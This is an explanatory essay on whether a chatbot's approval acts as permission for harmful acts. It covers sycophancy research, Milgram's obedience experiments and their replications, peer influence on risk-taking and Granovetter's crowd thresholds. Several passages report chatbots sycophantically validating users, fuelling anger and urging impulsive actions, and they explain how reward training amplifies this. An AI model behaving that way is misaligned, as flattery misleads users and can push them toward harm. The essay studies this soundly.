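# Chatbot approval and the psychology of permission to act

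## What does it mean to give someone permission to act?

In the psychological sense, permission is a signal that something a person is already inclined to do is acceptable. People get such signals from friends, superiors and crowds, and many now also consult chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated that people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of conversations with its chatbot Claude. Reports have linked chatbots' approval to self-harm and suicide, which raises the questions of whether such approval makes harmful acts more likely and whether it does so more than approval from another person.

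Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his brother drafts an angry message, pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether he would be justified in sending it. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense and that he has every right to send it. He then sends it. He might have done so anyway, but if the reply influenced him, it could have done so in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

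| Influence | What it is | A reply of that kind | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A signal that an act the person is already inclined towards is acceptable | "You'd be within your rights to send that." | He wanted to send it before he asked, wants it no more strongly afterwards, and has fewer scruples |
| Encouragement | A push towards the act | "Send it. You'll feel better." | His wish to send it grows, and the same reply moves some people who had no such wish |
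| Instruction | A direction to act, from a source the person thinks he should obey | "Send it now, then block his number." | He complies without wanting to, and stops complying if the source loses its standing |
| Dare | A challenge that makes holding back look like weakness | "You won't send it. You never stand up to him." | The effect fades when nobody will learn whether he acted |
| Practical help | Means of carrying out the act | A sharper draft of the message | The help works equally well when it comes with disapproval |
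| Change of belief | A new view of the facts | "He clearly meant to humiliate you." | His account of the quarrel changes, and correcting it removes the wish to send |

A single reply can permit an action, add to the motive for it and encourage it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the results as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. Validation may only give permission, while fuelling anger adds to the motive and urging an impulsive action is encouragement. OpenAI called all of these sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its user more than the facts or ordinary human judgement warrant.

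The text alone can show whether a reply is an affirmation, which is a reply that approves of what the user has done or plans to do, but whether it works as permission depends on the reader. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". This reply contradicts the user's statement but approves of their conduct, so a researcher who counted only agreement with stated claims would miss it. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read replies meant as neutral as implicit approval. A chatbot that tidies an angry message without comment may therefore also have given permission.

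### The threshold

The simplest account of how permission could work sets motive against restraint. Let M stand for the strength of the man's wish to send the message, and R for everything that holds him back, such as guilt, fear of the consequences and affection for his brother. He acts when

M > R

The threshold is the strength of motive at which restraint gives way. Approval that adds nothing to M may still lower R by some amount a, and he then acts when M > R − a. Suppose his restraint stands at 7 and approval takes 2 off it. With a motive of 6 he now sends the message, which he would not have done unprompted. With a motive of 3 he still holds back, and with a motive of 8 he never needed the approval. Permission changes the outcome only for people whose motive lies in the band just below their threshold. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter's thresholds for crowds count something else, the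 number of other people already acting.)

Psychologists who study aggression use a fuller version. *The I3 Model* (Finkel and Hall, 2017) divides motive into instigation, the immediate event that would give most people an urge to act, and impellance, whatever makes this person's urge stronger than usual. Inhibition is whatever restrains the urge. Its example is the writer Arthur Koestler, who threw a bar glass at Jean-Paul Sartre's head on a drunken night in 1947. The instigation was Sartre's attempt to seduce Koestler's wife at the table. Hours of political argument supplied the impellance, and drink had weakened Koestler's inhibition. The model applies to any behaviour. Under it, violence is most likely when the urge is strong and the restraint is weak.

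The act alone can't show whether the reply strengthened the man's wish or weakened his scruples. If encouragement adds an amount e to his motive M, he acts when M + e > R. If it instead lowers his restraint R by e, he acts when M > R − e, which is the same condition. Finkel and Hall acknowledge this problem in research on aggression generally. In one 35-day diary study, participants chose each day how many pins to stick into a doll that stood for their partner. They used the most pins when they were vengeful by temperament, had felt strongly provoked that day and felt little commitment to the relationship. Finkel and Hall treat commitment as a restraint, but allow that it might instead have softened the urge to retaliate. They add that some influences, such as a belief that aggression is an effective way to settle conflicts, probably both strengthen the urge and weaken restraint. A chatbot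 that told the man his message would finally make his brother listen could well have both effects.

To help distinguish permission from encouragement, researchers can measure people's wish to act and their scruples separately, before and after the chatbot's reply. They can also study people with almost no motive. Even with no restraint, these people would have little reason to act, so permission alone should not change their behavior, while encouragement might.

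### How approval could lower restraint

Approval may supply a justification. In the 1950s the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept the rules they break, and use excuses to silence their own objections. White and Crandall (2022) summarise a similar, later model of prejudice, in which people have a genuine prejudice and want to voice it, but suppress it because they know others disapprove, until a justification allows them to express it. White and Crandall suggest that seeing a prejudiced remark as authentic can serve as a justification. For the man with the message, the words "after what he said to you" might be justification enough.

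Approval may also spread the blame. Displacement of responsibility means treating another party as answerable for one's own act. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites work by Cai and Mattingly which suggests that people who delegate a judgement to a machine can feel less responsible, even when the machine only advises. The paper also discusses Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the user of a supposedly intelligent system gets the blame when it fails. So the man may feel that the decision was partly the chatbot's, while his brother holds him responsible for all of it.

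Finally, approval may signal what other people accept. A friend who says "anyone would send that" is describing a norm. It is less clear how well a chatbot's approval reflects such norms. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) gives arguments both ways. Norms arise among humans, so a human adviser might be the better guide to them. But a language model learns from many people's writing, so a user might take its advice as closer to general opinion than one person's view.

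Their experiment is one of the few to measure all of these routes. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, so they could lie undetected, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some first read a short text that urged them to report a high number, others read one that urged honesty, and a comparison group read nothing. Honest reports would average 3.5. The comparison group averaged 3.98, so some people lied even without advice. The average was 4.59 among people who read dishonest advice from an AI without knowing whether a person or a program had written it, and 4.00 among those who read honest advice from the same AI. Advice changed reports only in the direction that earned more money, as one would expect if it worked mainly by freeing people to act on a temptation they already had. But the dishonest texts urged people to lie, so they gave encouragement as well as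 permission.

After reporting their rolls, participants who knew who had written their advice rated the justifiability of over-reporting at 41 out of 100 if the advice was dishonest and 28 if it was honest. Those who read dishonest advice also thought over-reporting more common and more appropriate. When Leib and colleagues analysed the ratings together, people who found over-reporting more justifiable or more common had reported higher rolls. The share of blame they assigned to the adviser did not predict what they reported. Most took more of the blame themselves, with an average rating of about 28 on a scale where 50 meant an equal split. This is only weak evidence for justification and norms over displaced responsibility, because people gave the ratings after reporting their rolls and may have been excusing what they had just done.

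These routes are strongest when a person sees the adviser as an authorizing voice, a source whose approval settles whether an act is allowed. Some people may already see chatbots this way. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair", even when the replies only echoed what the participants had written.

### Why chatbots tend to approve

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Its developers then train it further to give replies that people find useful. OpenAI says its staff first train the model on examples of ideal replies, then use a set of reward signals to score the model's own replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Many developers get part of the score from a reward model, a second program trained on human raters' choices between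 pairs of replies.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this affects agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model at first approves of the angry message half the time, and approving replies score one point higher than critical ones. With β at 1 it will approve 73% of the time, and with β at 2, 88%. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. The shift is smaller if the model already strongly favours one answer. If it had approved only 1% of the time, the same training with β at 1 would raise that to less than 3%. Whether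 an angry message is justified has no textbook answer, so training can probably shift the model's replies more than it could on a question of fact.

Choosing replies by their reward-model scores can increase or reduce agreement with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

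Human raters prefer flattery less than is usually claimed, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded replies from three large collections of human ratings. In every collection, the preferred reply was most often exactly as agreeable as its rival. Where the two differed, raters leaned towards the more agreeable reply by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often most strongly where the user was right.

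The exception matters for the man with the message. For mistaken claims about morals and personal relations, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own questions. It was 3.4 points among paid workers playing the part of a user, and slightly negative in a collection from annotators in five countries. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. These figures are consistent with that, although the collections also differ in other respects. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also support the conjecture. People who discussed their own or imagined conflicts rated approving replies about 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones.

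A thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

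The problem has sources besides ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training. Developers can train against the tendency. Anthropic built practice conversations in which users pushed back against the model's first answer, and its next model was sycophantic half as often when giving relationship advice, though the company could not say how much of the drop came from that change.

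### Two comparisons

To test whether approval makes an act more likely than no conversation would, researchers need a comparison group of equally tempted people who asked nobody. Comparing people who consult chatbots with people who do not would be misleading, because those who ask whether they may send an angry message have usually already written one. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral group, so some or all of the difference they found could come from critical replies that held people back. Leib and colleagues did include a group that received no advice, and their result suggests that approval makes people more likely to tell small lies for small sums. Records of real conversations cannot supply such a group. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

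Whether a chatbot's approval raises the chance of acting more than a human's depends partly on the source effect, the difference it makes who people think is speaking when the words are the same. Leib and colleagues found no sign of this effect. Advice written by a person and advice written by an AI had much the same influence even when readers were told which they were reading. After the AI's dishonest advice, reports averaged 4.61 when the source was named and 4.59 when it was not. The AI was GPT-J, a 2021 model far weaker than present chatbots, and readers saw one short text and could not reply to it.

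Even if approval has the same effect whoever gives it, chatbots could do more harm than friends by approving more often. Suppose approval adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the man sends his message, and any other answer adds nothing. If his friends would approve one time in five, asking them adds 2 points on average. Asking a chatbot that approves half the time adds 5 points, and he can ask it at any hour.

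## What do obedience experiments show about harm done on someone else's authority?

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on harm done on someone else's authority, at Yale University. He mostly tested instruction rather than permission, because his participants had volunteered to help with research and had no evident wish to hurt anyone. But in a few versions nobody gave orders, so his results also let us compare instruction with weaker kinds of approval.

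Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described the first version of his obedience experiment. He recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory and paid them $4.50 each, which they could keep whatever happened. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who posed as another volunteer. The man and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the accountant, who knew this, always became the learner.

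The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The experimenter gave the teacher a real 45-volt shock to make the machine convincing, but the learner never received any shocks.

The teacher tested the learner's memory of word pairs. He had to give a shock for every wrong answer, each one switch higher than the last. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

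If the teacher balked, the experimenter used four prods in order, moving to the next only if the last one failed. He began with "Please continue", then told the teacher that the experiment required him to go on, then called it "absolutely essential" that he do so, and finally said, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. When a teacher asked about injury, the experimenter said the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage.

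Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts, nine of them at 300 or 315. Psychology students who had read a description of the experiment expected about 1% of people to reach the maximum. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh, so they do not seem to have been acting on a suppressed wish to hurt someone.

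### Changing who approves

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten records. The table compares Milgram's standard version, in which the learner's cries came through the wall, with the versions most relevant to permission. The "fellow participants" in the table were all actors.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
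|---|---|
| Standard: the experimenter is in the room and tells the participant to go on | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| A fellow participant presses the switches while the real one reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow participants urge the real one to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves and puts a fellow participant in charge of the shock levels | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The experimenter leaves recorded instructions and a telephone number | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
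| The experimenter leaves only a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The experimenter leaves the levels to the participant, and a fellow participant suggests them | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Three participants each propose a level, the lowest counts, and the two actors always go higher | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
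| The participant alone chooses every level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Participants who chose every shock level themselves came closest to having only permission. They were free to use any switch, and only one of the 40 went to the top. This fits the threshold account, in which permission should do little to people who have no wish to act. When fellow participants pushed for higher shocks but nobody gave an order, about one in five went to the top. When an experimenter directed them, more than six in ten did. So permission seems to have had almost no effect, encouragement some, and instruction far more. The groups were small, though, and the versions differed in other ways. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry analysed 21 of the versions together, covering 740 people, and found that whether participants were given explicit directions had the strongest effect of anything they examined.

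The status of the person in charge mattered less than textbooks often suggest. When the experimenter handed control to someone who looked like an ordinary volunteer, 11 of 20 participants still gave the maximum shock. Milgram also moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 gave the maximum shock. In the combined analysis, the prestige of the setting had no reliable effect.

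Disagreement reduced obedience sharply. When two experimenters gave conflicting directions, only 4 of 20 participants continued to 450 volts. This count comes from the second part of the session because the first part ended at 150 volts. Two fellow participants who refused cut obedience by 52.5 percentage points compared with the standard version, while two who urged the participant on, as the experimenter was already doing, raised it by only 10 points.

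The highest obedience rate was among participants who read out the test while someone else pressed the switches. Of these 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. Displaced responsibility is one possible reason, since each could see the person at the switches as the one doing the harm. But helping is also easier than giving a shock, and nobody measured how responsible these participants felt at the time.

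### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees would no longer allow the full procedure. In 2009 Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, published a shortened version. As the British Psychological Society explains, he had noticed that 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first protested, went on to give the maximum shock of 450 volts. Burger therefore ended his sessions at 150 volts. At that point 70% of his participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79% of those willing to continue had given the maximum shock, as in Milgram's experiments, they would have made up about 55% of all Burger's participants.

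Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a 2026 textbook chapter, reports that these participants obeyed as often as those who saw no refusal. This may not contradict Milgram's result, because Burger used one refuser where Milgram used two, and ended his sessions at the point where many of Milgram's participants had only begun to resist. The effect of a single refuser therefore remains uncertain.

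Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland have run several more experiments, which end at the tenth of the 30 switches, again 150 volts. In the first, reported in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), 90% of 80 people pressed all ten. *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) compared male and female experimenters, again with 80 people. 90% of participants fully obeyed the man and 88% the woman, a difference of one person. The の researchers also asked 793 people online to imagine the situation, and the experimenter's sex again made no difference. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) adds that people with more sexist attitudes said they would give more shocks, whether the imagined professor was a man or a woman. Grzyb and his colleagues suspect that such people have more respect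 for hierarchy in general.

The Polish 90% is the share of participants who reached 150 volts, while Milgram's 65% is the share who reached 450, so the difference doesn't show that people have become more obedient. All 40 men in Milgram's first version went past 150 volts. Burger's 70% is not directly comparable with the Polish figures either, because his participants heard the learner demand to be let out. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, removed that demand on ethical grounds. Their participants heard grunts and increasingly loud cries of pain, but nobody asked them to stop.

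That experiment also tested whether contact with the victim strengthens restraint. Half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, and the rest only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the other 40. The difference could be due to chance, though the experimenter had to prod those who had taught him more often. Fear of the consequences doesn't seem to have restrained people. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) told some participants that they would later change places with the learner, and these participants obeyed as often as the rest.

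### Submission or shared purpose?

In 1974 Milgram explained his results with the idea of an "agentic state". He argued that people normally direct their own behaviour and feel responsible for it, but under an authority they can come to see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. They then feel responsible to the authority rather than for what they do. They may still be distressed, as many of his participants were, but feel unable to stop.

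The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher proposed a rival theory, engaged followership. They argue that participants were torn between the experimenter, who represented science, and the learner, who represented ordinary people. Those who identified more with the scientific project continued because they thought it worthwhile. On this view, people still use their own judgement to decide whom to follow.

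The four prods can be used to test the two theories. If people in an agentic state carry out orders, the plainest order should work best. In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) asked 25 people to classify the prods. Most saw "Please continue" as a request, and 76% called the fourth prod ("You have no other choice") an order. Of the people who heard each prod in Burger's replication, 64% continued after the first, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth. Milgram's recordings show a similar pattern. In *Obedience without orders*, Gibson (2019) reports that the experimenter used the fourth prod on 23 people in two of the versions. Only two gave any further shocks, and one of them went on to 450 volts.

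However, people heard the fourth prod only after they had resisted the other three, and by then they may have made up their minds. Haslam, Reicher and Birney therefore gave each participant only one of Milgram's prods. They asked 100 volunteers to look at 30 photographs online and choose a negative word for the people in each. The series began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task grew more unpleasant. After each photograph, participants saw their prod and could continue or stop. Those told that the experiment required them to continue got through 26.9 photographs on average, and those told they had no choice got through 19.5.

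The order did not rank last on another measure, the share of people who reached the final picture. That share was 44% for the order, 64% for the appeal to the experiment and 24% for "Please continue". With 25 people in each group, the gap between the order and the appeal to the experiment was not statistically reliable on this measure. The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a reason more than to a bare command, but it does not show that a command is the weakest prod. Grzyb and Doliński object that the experiment has little to do with Milgram's situation, since nobody got hurt and no authority was present to apply pressure.

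They also defend the agentic state against the evidence on the fourth prod. They argue that a polite request from a superior can sound like a command, so people who gave in to "Please continue" may have been obeying after all. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it would then be supported whether requests or orders worked. They add that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. This explanation fits their own experiments, in which participants heard the promise at least three times, but it fits Milgram's less well because his 1963 report mentions only a promise that participants could keep their pay.

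Engaged followership also has problems. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 interviews that Milgram's team held with participants after their sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, fewer than a quarter of those who had obeyed mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 used the word "science" or "scientific". Gibson warns against treating such interviews as a record of what participants had been thinking, since they were justifying themselves to the people who had just run the experiment. But a more direct test also produced evidence against the theory. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) presented the shock experiment to some participants as science and to others as marketing research, and found no significant difference in obedience.

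Judgements about responsibility do not settle the matter either. Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Doliński report that people who had refused to go on mostly blamed themselves, while those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. That gap would probably be much larger if those who obeyed had handed responsibility over completely. But participants gave these ratings after the act, as in the die-rolling experiment on AI advice, and their view of it may have changed by then.

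Participants may also have obeyed because they were afraid of causing a scene. Milgram noted that they would have felt rude breaking off to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis that divides versions of his experiment by whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. An average of 55% of participants continued to the end when it did, compared with 11% when it did not. Fear of a clash would help explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room, without assuming that people had stopped thinking or become devoted to science. However, the versions were grouped long after the experiments, and those that avoided a clash often lacked clear instructions too.

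### What the recordings reveal

Material in Milgram's archive has raised doubts about the accuracy of his published account. The recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods. Gibson describes some of the experimenter's remarks as closer to persuasion than to the use of authority. The reported obedience rates may therefore reflect more argument, of more kinds, than the script implies. Milgram's notes also suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously. If people continued because they guessed that nobody was getting hurt, the results overstate their willingness to cause harm.

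Milgram had anticipated the second criticism. He asked the men in his first version to rate how painful the last few shocks had been on a 14-point scale, and their average rating was 13.4. Their distress during the sessions also suggests that many believed the shocks were real. More recently, Grzyb and Doliński questioned their participants afterwards and found nobody who doubted the shocks. Disbelief is therefore unlikely to explain all of the obedience, but Grzyb and Doliński's sessions ended at 150 volts. More of Milgram's participants may have become suspicious later, when an experimenter calmly told them to go on shocking a man who had fallen silent.

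Some participants needed very little prompting. Gibson transcribed one man's session from a version in which participants had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. The learner refused to touch the plate and said he wanted no more shocks. The experimenter asked the participant to push the hand down, adding "please", and he did. He went on to 450 volts without once objecting, and the experimenter never told him that he had no choice. Gibson concludes that obedience doesn't require orders, because authority can lie in the whole arrangement of laboratory, roles and routine. Departures from the scripted prods can hardly explain this man's obedience. He was unusual, though, as only 12 of the 40 people in that version reached 450 volts.

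### From the experimenter to a chatbot

A chatbot's user usually arrives with a plan and asks what the chatbot thinks of it, whereas Milgram's experimenter supplied the plan and told reluctant people to carry it out. The 65% obedience rate is therefore weak evidence of how many users would act on a chatbot's approval. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, one in 40 went to the maximum, but that rate can't serve as an estimate either, because those participants lacked the motive that a tempted user has.

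If many of Milgram's participants continued because they feared making a scene, a chatbot should have less influence over its users. A user who decides against sending an angry message can close the window without offending anyone. But 15 of 40 participants still gave the maximum shock with no experimenter in the room, only recorded instructions and a telephone number.

A chatbot might also influence people without giving orders. Gibson's participant treated a polite request as enough, and a user who thinks a chatbot can authorize actions might treat "you'd be within your rights" the same way. If the agentic state is real, the danger is that users let the chatbot decide for them. If engaged followership is closer to the truth, users still make the decision themselves, and approval matters because it makes their cause seem worthwhile. A chatbot could do that by praising a user's reasons, without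 claiming any authority, although the cause would be the user's own rather than an institution's.

Milgram's experimenter also told people that the shocks would do no lasting damage, which gave them a new belief about the harm as well as a reason to go on. A chatbot does much the same when it tells the man with the angry message that his brother will soon get over it. Milgram did not vary this reassurance separately, so his results cannot show how much of the obedience depended on it.

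The findings on dissent probably apply better to chatbots, since dissent does not depend on the experimenter's power to command. Most participants stopped early when two others refused or when a second experimenter objected, which is one argument for chatbots that raise objections. But one person's refusal made no difference in Burger's study, which is a reason for caution.

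## Do dares, encouragement and crowds make people more likely to act?

We can learn little from Milgram's results about people who are already tempted. Experiments with peers are more relevant, because the risky choice usually offers something the participant wants, such as money, points or a faster journey. In many of these experiments, teenagers play driving games.

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, tested 306 people: adolescents of 13 to 16, youths of 18 to 22 and adults of 24 or over. Each person answered two questionnaires about risk and played a driving game, either alone or with two others of the same age. Players did better if they kept driving after a traffic light turned yellow, but they risked a crash. People in groups took more risks and focused more on the benefits of risk than on its dangers. In Steinberg's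 later summary of the driving results, company doubled risk-taking among the adolescents, raised it by half among the youths and made no difference to the adults. The companions were free to call out advice, so the experiment could not separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of what the audience said.

In simulator studies the passenger is often an actor. Bingham, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2016), in *Peer passenger norms and pressure*, put 53 boys aged 16 and 17 in a car surrounded by screens. Each drove once alone and once with an actor whom he took for another participant. The actor arrived late and apologised, telling some boys that he normally drove much faster but had hit every red light, and the others that he tended to drive slowly. Driver and passenger then had to imagine they were on their way to a concert whose doors would close in 20 minutes. During the drive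 the actor gave directions and dropped mild hints, such as mentioning that the speed limit was 70, but he never told the driver to speed up or slow down.

The boys drove more riskily with the passenger who accepted risk than with the cautious one or alone. For each boy, Bingham and colleagues calculated the ratio of how often he failed to stop at yellow lights with a passenger to how often he did so alone. This ratio was 2.2 times as high with the risk-accepting passenger as with the cautious one. For overtaking, it was about ten times as high, but with so few drivers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 73. Open encouragement has similar effects. In *Susceptible to Social Influence*, Shepherd, Lane and colleagues (2011) found that college students drove faster and had more accidents when passengers encouraged them to take risks. Students drove more safely with passengers who encouraged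 them to slow down than they did alone.

### Watching and urging

An audience that says nothing has little effect on risk-taking. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) combined 186 results from 53 reports, with more than 5,000 participants. Adolescents took more risks when peers watched them, but only by 0.16 of a standard deviation, which means the average adolescent with an audience takes more risks than about 56% of those without one. The effect was statistically reliable only when the peers expressed a liking for risk.

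Reynolds, MacPherson and colleagues, in *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents*, found the same pattern in 183 people aged 18 to 20. Participants first did a risk-taking task alone in the laboratory, then repeated it alone, with peers who were present, or with peers who encouraged them. Only encouragement increased their risk-taking. Encouragement seems to affect adults too. Lorenz and Kray (2022) describe a gambling experiment by Haddad and colleagues in which a peer who encouraged risk affected both adolescents and adults, while a peer who just watched affected only adolescents.

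Real friends can encourage or discourage risk-taking. In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, Centifanti, Modecki and colleagues studied 675 students in the north-west of England, in groups of three friends. In some groups, one friend drove through 20 simulated junctions while the other two called out advice. In the rest, all three drove separately in the same room, wearing headphones and unable to see each other's screens. When friends could call out advice, drivers with risk-loving friends crashed more and drivers with cautious friends crashed less. The difference was about one crash for every ten points on a 10-to-40 scale of the two friends' taste for risk. When all three drove separately, the friends' taste for risk made no difference to crashes.

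None of these experiments isolates permission, because the peers who encouraged risk also pushed people towards it. An earlier simulator study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence of Friends is Risky for Teens*, comes closer. Teenage drivers ran more red lights with a passenger than alone, and ran the most with one who seemed to accept risk but applied no pressure. Believing that the passenger would not mind may have been enough to make them take more risks. They may also have wanted to impress him, in which case his attitude gave them a new motive as well as removing a reason to hold back.

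Dares and approval can have quite different effects. In *When Do those “Risk-Taking Adolescents” Take Risks?*, Wagemaker, Huizenga and colleagues (2020) asked 356 Dutch adolescents to pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned a cent, but if the balloon burst, the player lost everything earned on it. Some played alone. Others saw photographs of three peers and heard recorded voices that either praised them for going on ("You are cool if you continue") or taunted them ("If you stop you are chicken"). About half the players had a mild or borderline intellectual disability, defined as an IQ between 50 and 85 and problems in social adaptation.

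| Players | Average pumps alone | With praise | With taunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Boys with an intellectual disability | 27.2 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Other boys | 36.2 | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| Girls with an intellectual disability | 31.6 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Other girls | 31.3 | 31.3 | 33.8 |

Taunts raised the overall average, but praise did not. The increase came mainly from boys with an intellectual disability, the only one of the four groups in which taunts had a statistically reliable effect. Dares therefore seem able to influence some people whom approval does not, though they may have little effect on most.

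The failure of praise is weak evidence against permission, because pumping a balloon breaks no rule and harms nobody. Players had no guilt for approval to relieve, unlike the people who lied for money in the die-rolling experiment. The odds the researchers set made about 64 pumps the most profitable target, so the taunts pushed players towards a more profitable choice. Players interviewed afterwards also tended not to trust the recorded peers. Researchers have also used the balloon game to test whether a robot's urging can make people take risks.

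### How one person can tip a crowd

Peers can also influence people by acting first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's riot threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Each new rioter reduces the drawbacks by lowering everyone's chance of arrest. In the simpler model of motive and restraint, restraint (R) falls as the crowd grows, until it drops below motive (M) for one more person.

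Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The sight of two rioters brings in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the same person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker", although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

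The general rule needs only the distribution of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined after t steps. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Small differences can matter here too. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is slightly under 12.2, about six people riot, and if it is slightly over, almost everyone does.

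A little approval can therefore have a large effect if it reaches the right person. In the crowd where the riot failed, all 100 people would have rioted if a friend had persuaded one of the two people with threshold 2 to join after seeing a single rioter. The size of a riot is also a poor measure of how much the average rioter wanted one. These results describe an imaginary crowd, however, and real thresholds are hard to measure. A chatbot's user also sees nobody else act, so a private reply can start such a chain reaction only if the user then does something that others see.

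### Anonymity or group norms?

Granovetter did not ask where people's thresholds come from. In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo argued that anonymity, large groups, overstimulation and drink or drugs can make people less aware of themselves, so that they do things they would normally hold back from. Psychologists call this deindividuation.

A Halloween experiment that Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1976 seems to support him. A woman told children who came to the door to take one sweet each, then left them unsupervised with the bowl. About 8% of children who were alone and had given their names took more than they should have, compared with 57% of those who were anonymous and in a group. The children were already tempted, and nobody had to encourage them.

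The rival account comes from Stephen Reicher, who later helped to develop the theory of engaged followership, and his colleagues Russell Spears and Tom Postmes. They argue that people in a crowd still have an identity, the one they share with the group, and therefore follow the group's norms. Anonymity can strengthen this by making individual differences less noticeable. A crowd could therefore make its members kinder or crueller, depending on its norms.

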